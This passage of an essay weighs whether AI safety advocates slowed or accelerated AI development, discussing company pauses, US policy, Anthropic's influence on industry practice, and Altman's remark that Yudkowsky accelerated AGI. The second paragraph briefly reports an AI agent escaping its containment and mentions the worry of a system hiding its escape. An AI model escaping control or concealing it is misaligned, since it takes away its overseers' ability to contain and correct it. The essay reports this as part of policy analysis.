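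One reader answered that most people who want to buy time want it for alignment research, which builds up whether AI progress is fast or slow. Another thought advocates had already set off an arms race, the opposite of what they wanted, but still saw a use for delay. This reader argued that if AI is dangerous, there will probably be accidents that do damage without killing everyone, and slower development leaves more time to learn from them.

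OpenAI's September pause is a small example of how a slower pace could plausibly produce more care. After an agent got out, the company stopped and repaired the gap before going on. The example doesn't show that the same method would work on a system that can hide its escape, the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

Landau-Taylor's prediction about governments has been more accurate. The United States has restricted some releases but has not halted development, and it clearly wants the technology for itself. In early 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute. *Have we already lost?* describes the label as a failed negotiating tactic.

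That retrospective was pessimistic about much else. It said that ambitious attempts to understand models or to solve alignment in theory had mostly not paid off, that AI was advancing fast enough that it might almost fully automate programming by 2028, and that many of the American policies that had looked promising in 2024 were gone. It still answered no to the question in its title, because practical work on aligning current models had gone better than expected, governments outside the United States might gain influence, and hardly anyone wants to die. One reader thought the failed plan had belonged to one part of the community, while others had been working on alternatives all along.

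All this predates the pauses of August and September. Those pauses weaken the claim that danger levels in company policies would never stop anything, but they don't show that a company would keep to such a policy for a year while its competitors continued.

People who worked inside governments and companies give a more hopeful account. Muehlhauser attributes the safety institutes, company policies and export controls to years of quiet work. Amodei says Anthropic's example has influenced other companies. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so.

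Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures. Some evidence supports it: Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the White House then encouraged similar steps across the industry. But nearly all the gains that insiders list are rules and practices, which may well have made AI safer without delaying it.

### The charge that safety advocates sped AI up

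Landau-Taylor's harshest accusation is that people who warned about superintelligence helped create the companies now trying to build it. They persuaded entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, which made it look worth building. Altman partly supported this charge in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

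The AI safety community has an awkward history with AI companies. Musk helped fund OpenAI because he worried about the dangers of AI, and effective altruists provided much of Anthropic's early money. People from the field have kept joining these companies. *Have we already lost?* estimates that, after adjusting for skill, Anthropic employed the largest share of the field's talent in 2024 and a clear majority by 2026. It even claims that the community no longer exists independently. Readers called this an exaggeration, especially for governance and public campaigning, though one thought it plausible for technical work because many worrying behaviours don't appear in the small models that outsiders can study.

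The usual reply is that somebody else would have built these systems. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and the commercial rewards would eventually have attracted money even without people worried about extinction. Amodei adds that the size of the risk isn't fixed, so a careful company can make the world safer even if it also speeds up AI development. He writes that a company has the most influence over others when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

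The reply is stronger against the claim that AGI would never have come without safety advocates than against the claim that they brought it forward by a year or two, because early believers matter most when an idea is unpopular. But most of this happened before 2022. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already existed by then, so that year's alarm is hardly to blame for their founding, although some of the people it recruited have since gone to work for them.

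If safety advocates brought AGI forward by one year, making up for it would take nearly nine delays like Anthropic's, each shared by every leading company. Two such delays just before AGI would be enough if a week of research then is worth five ordinary weeks, as Larsen and colleagues thought possible.
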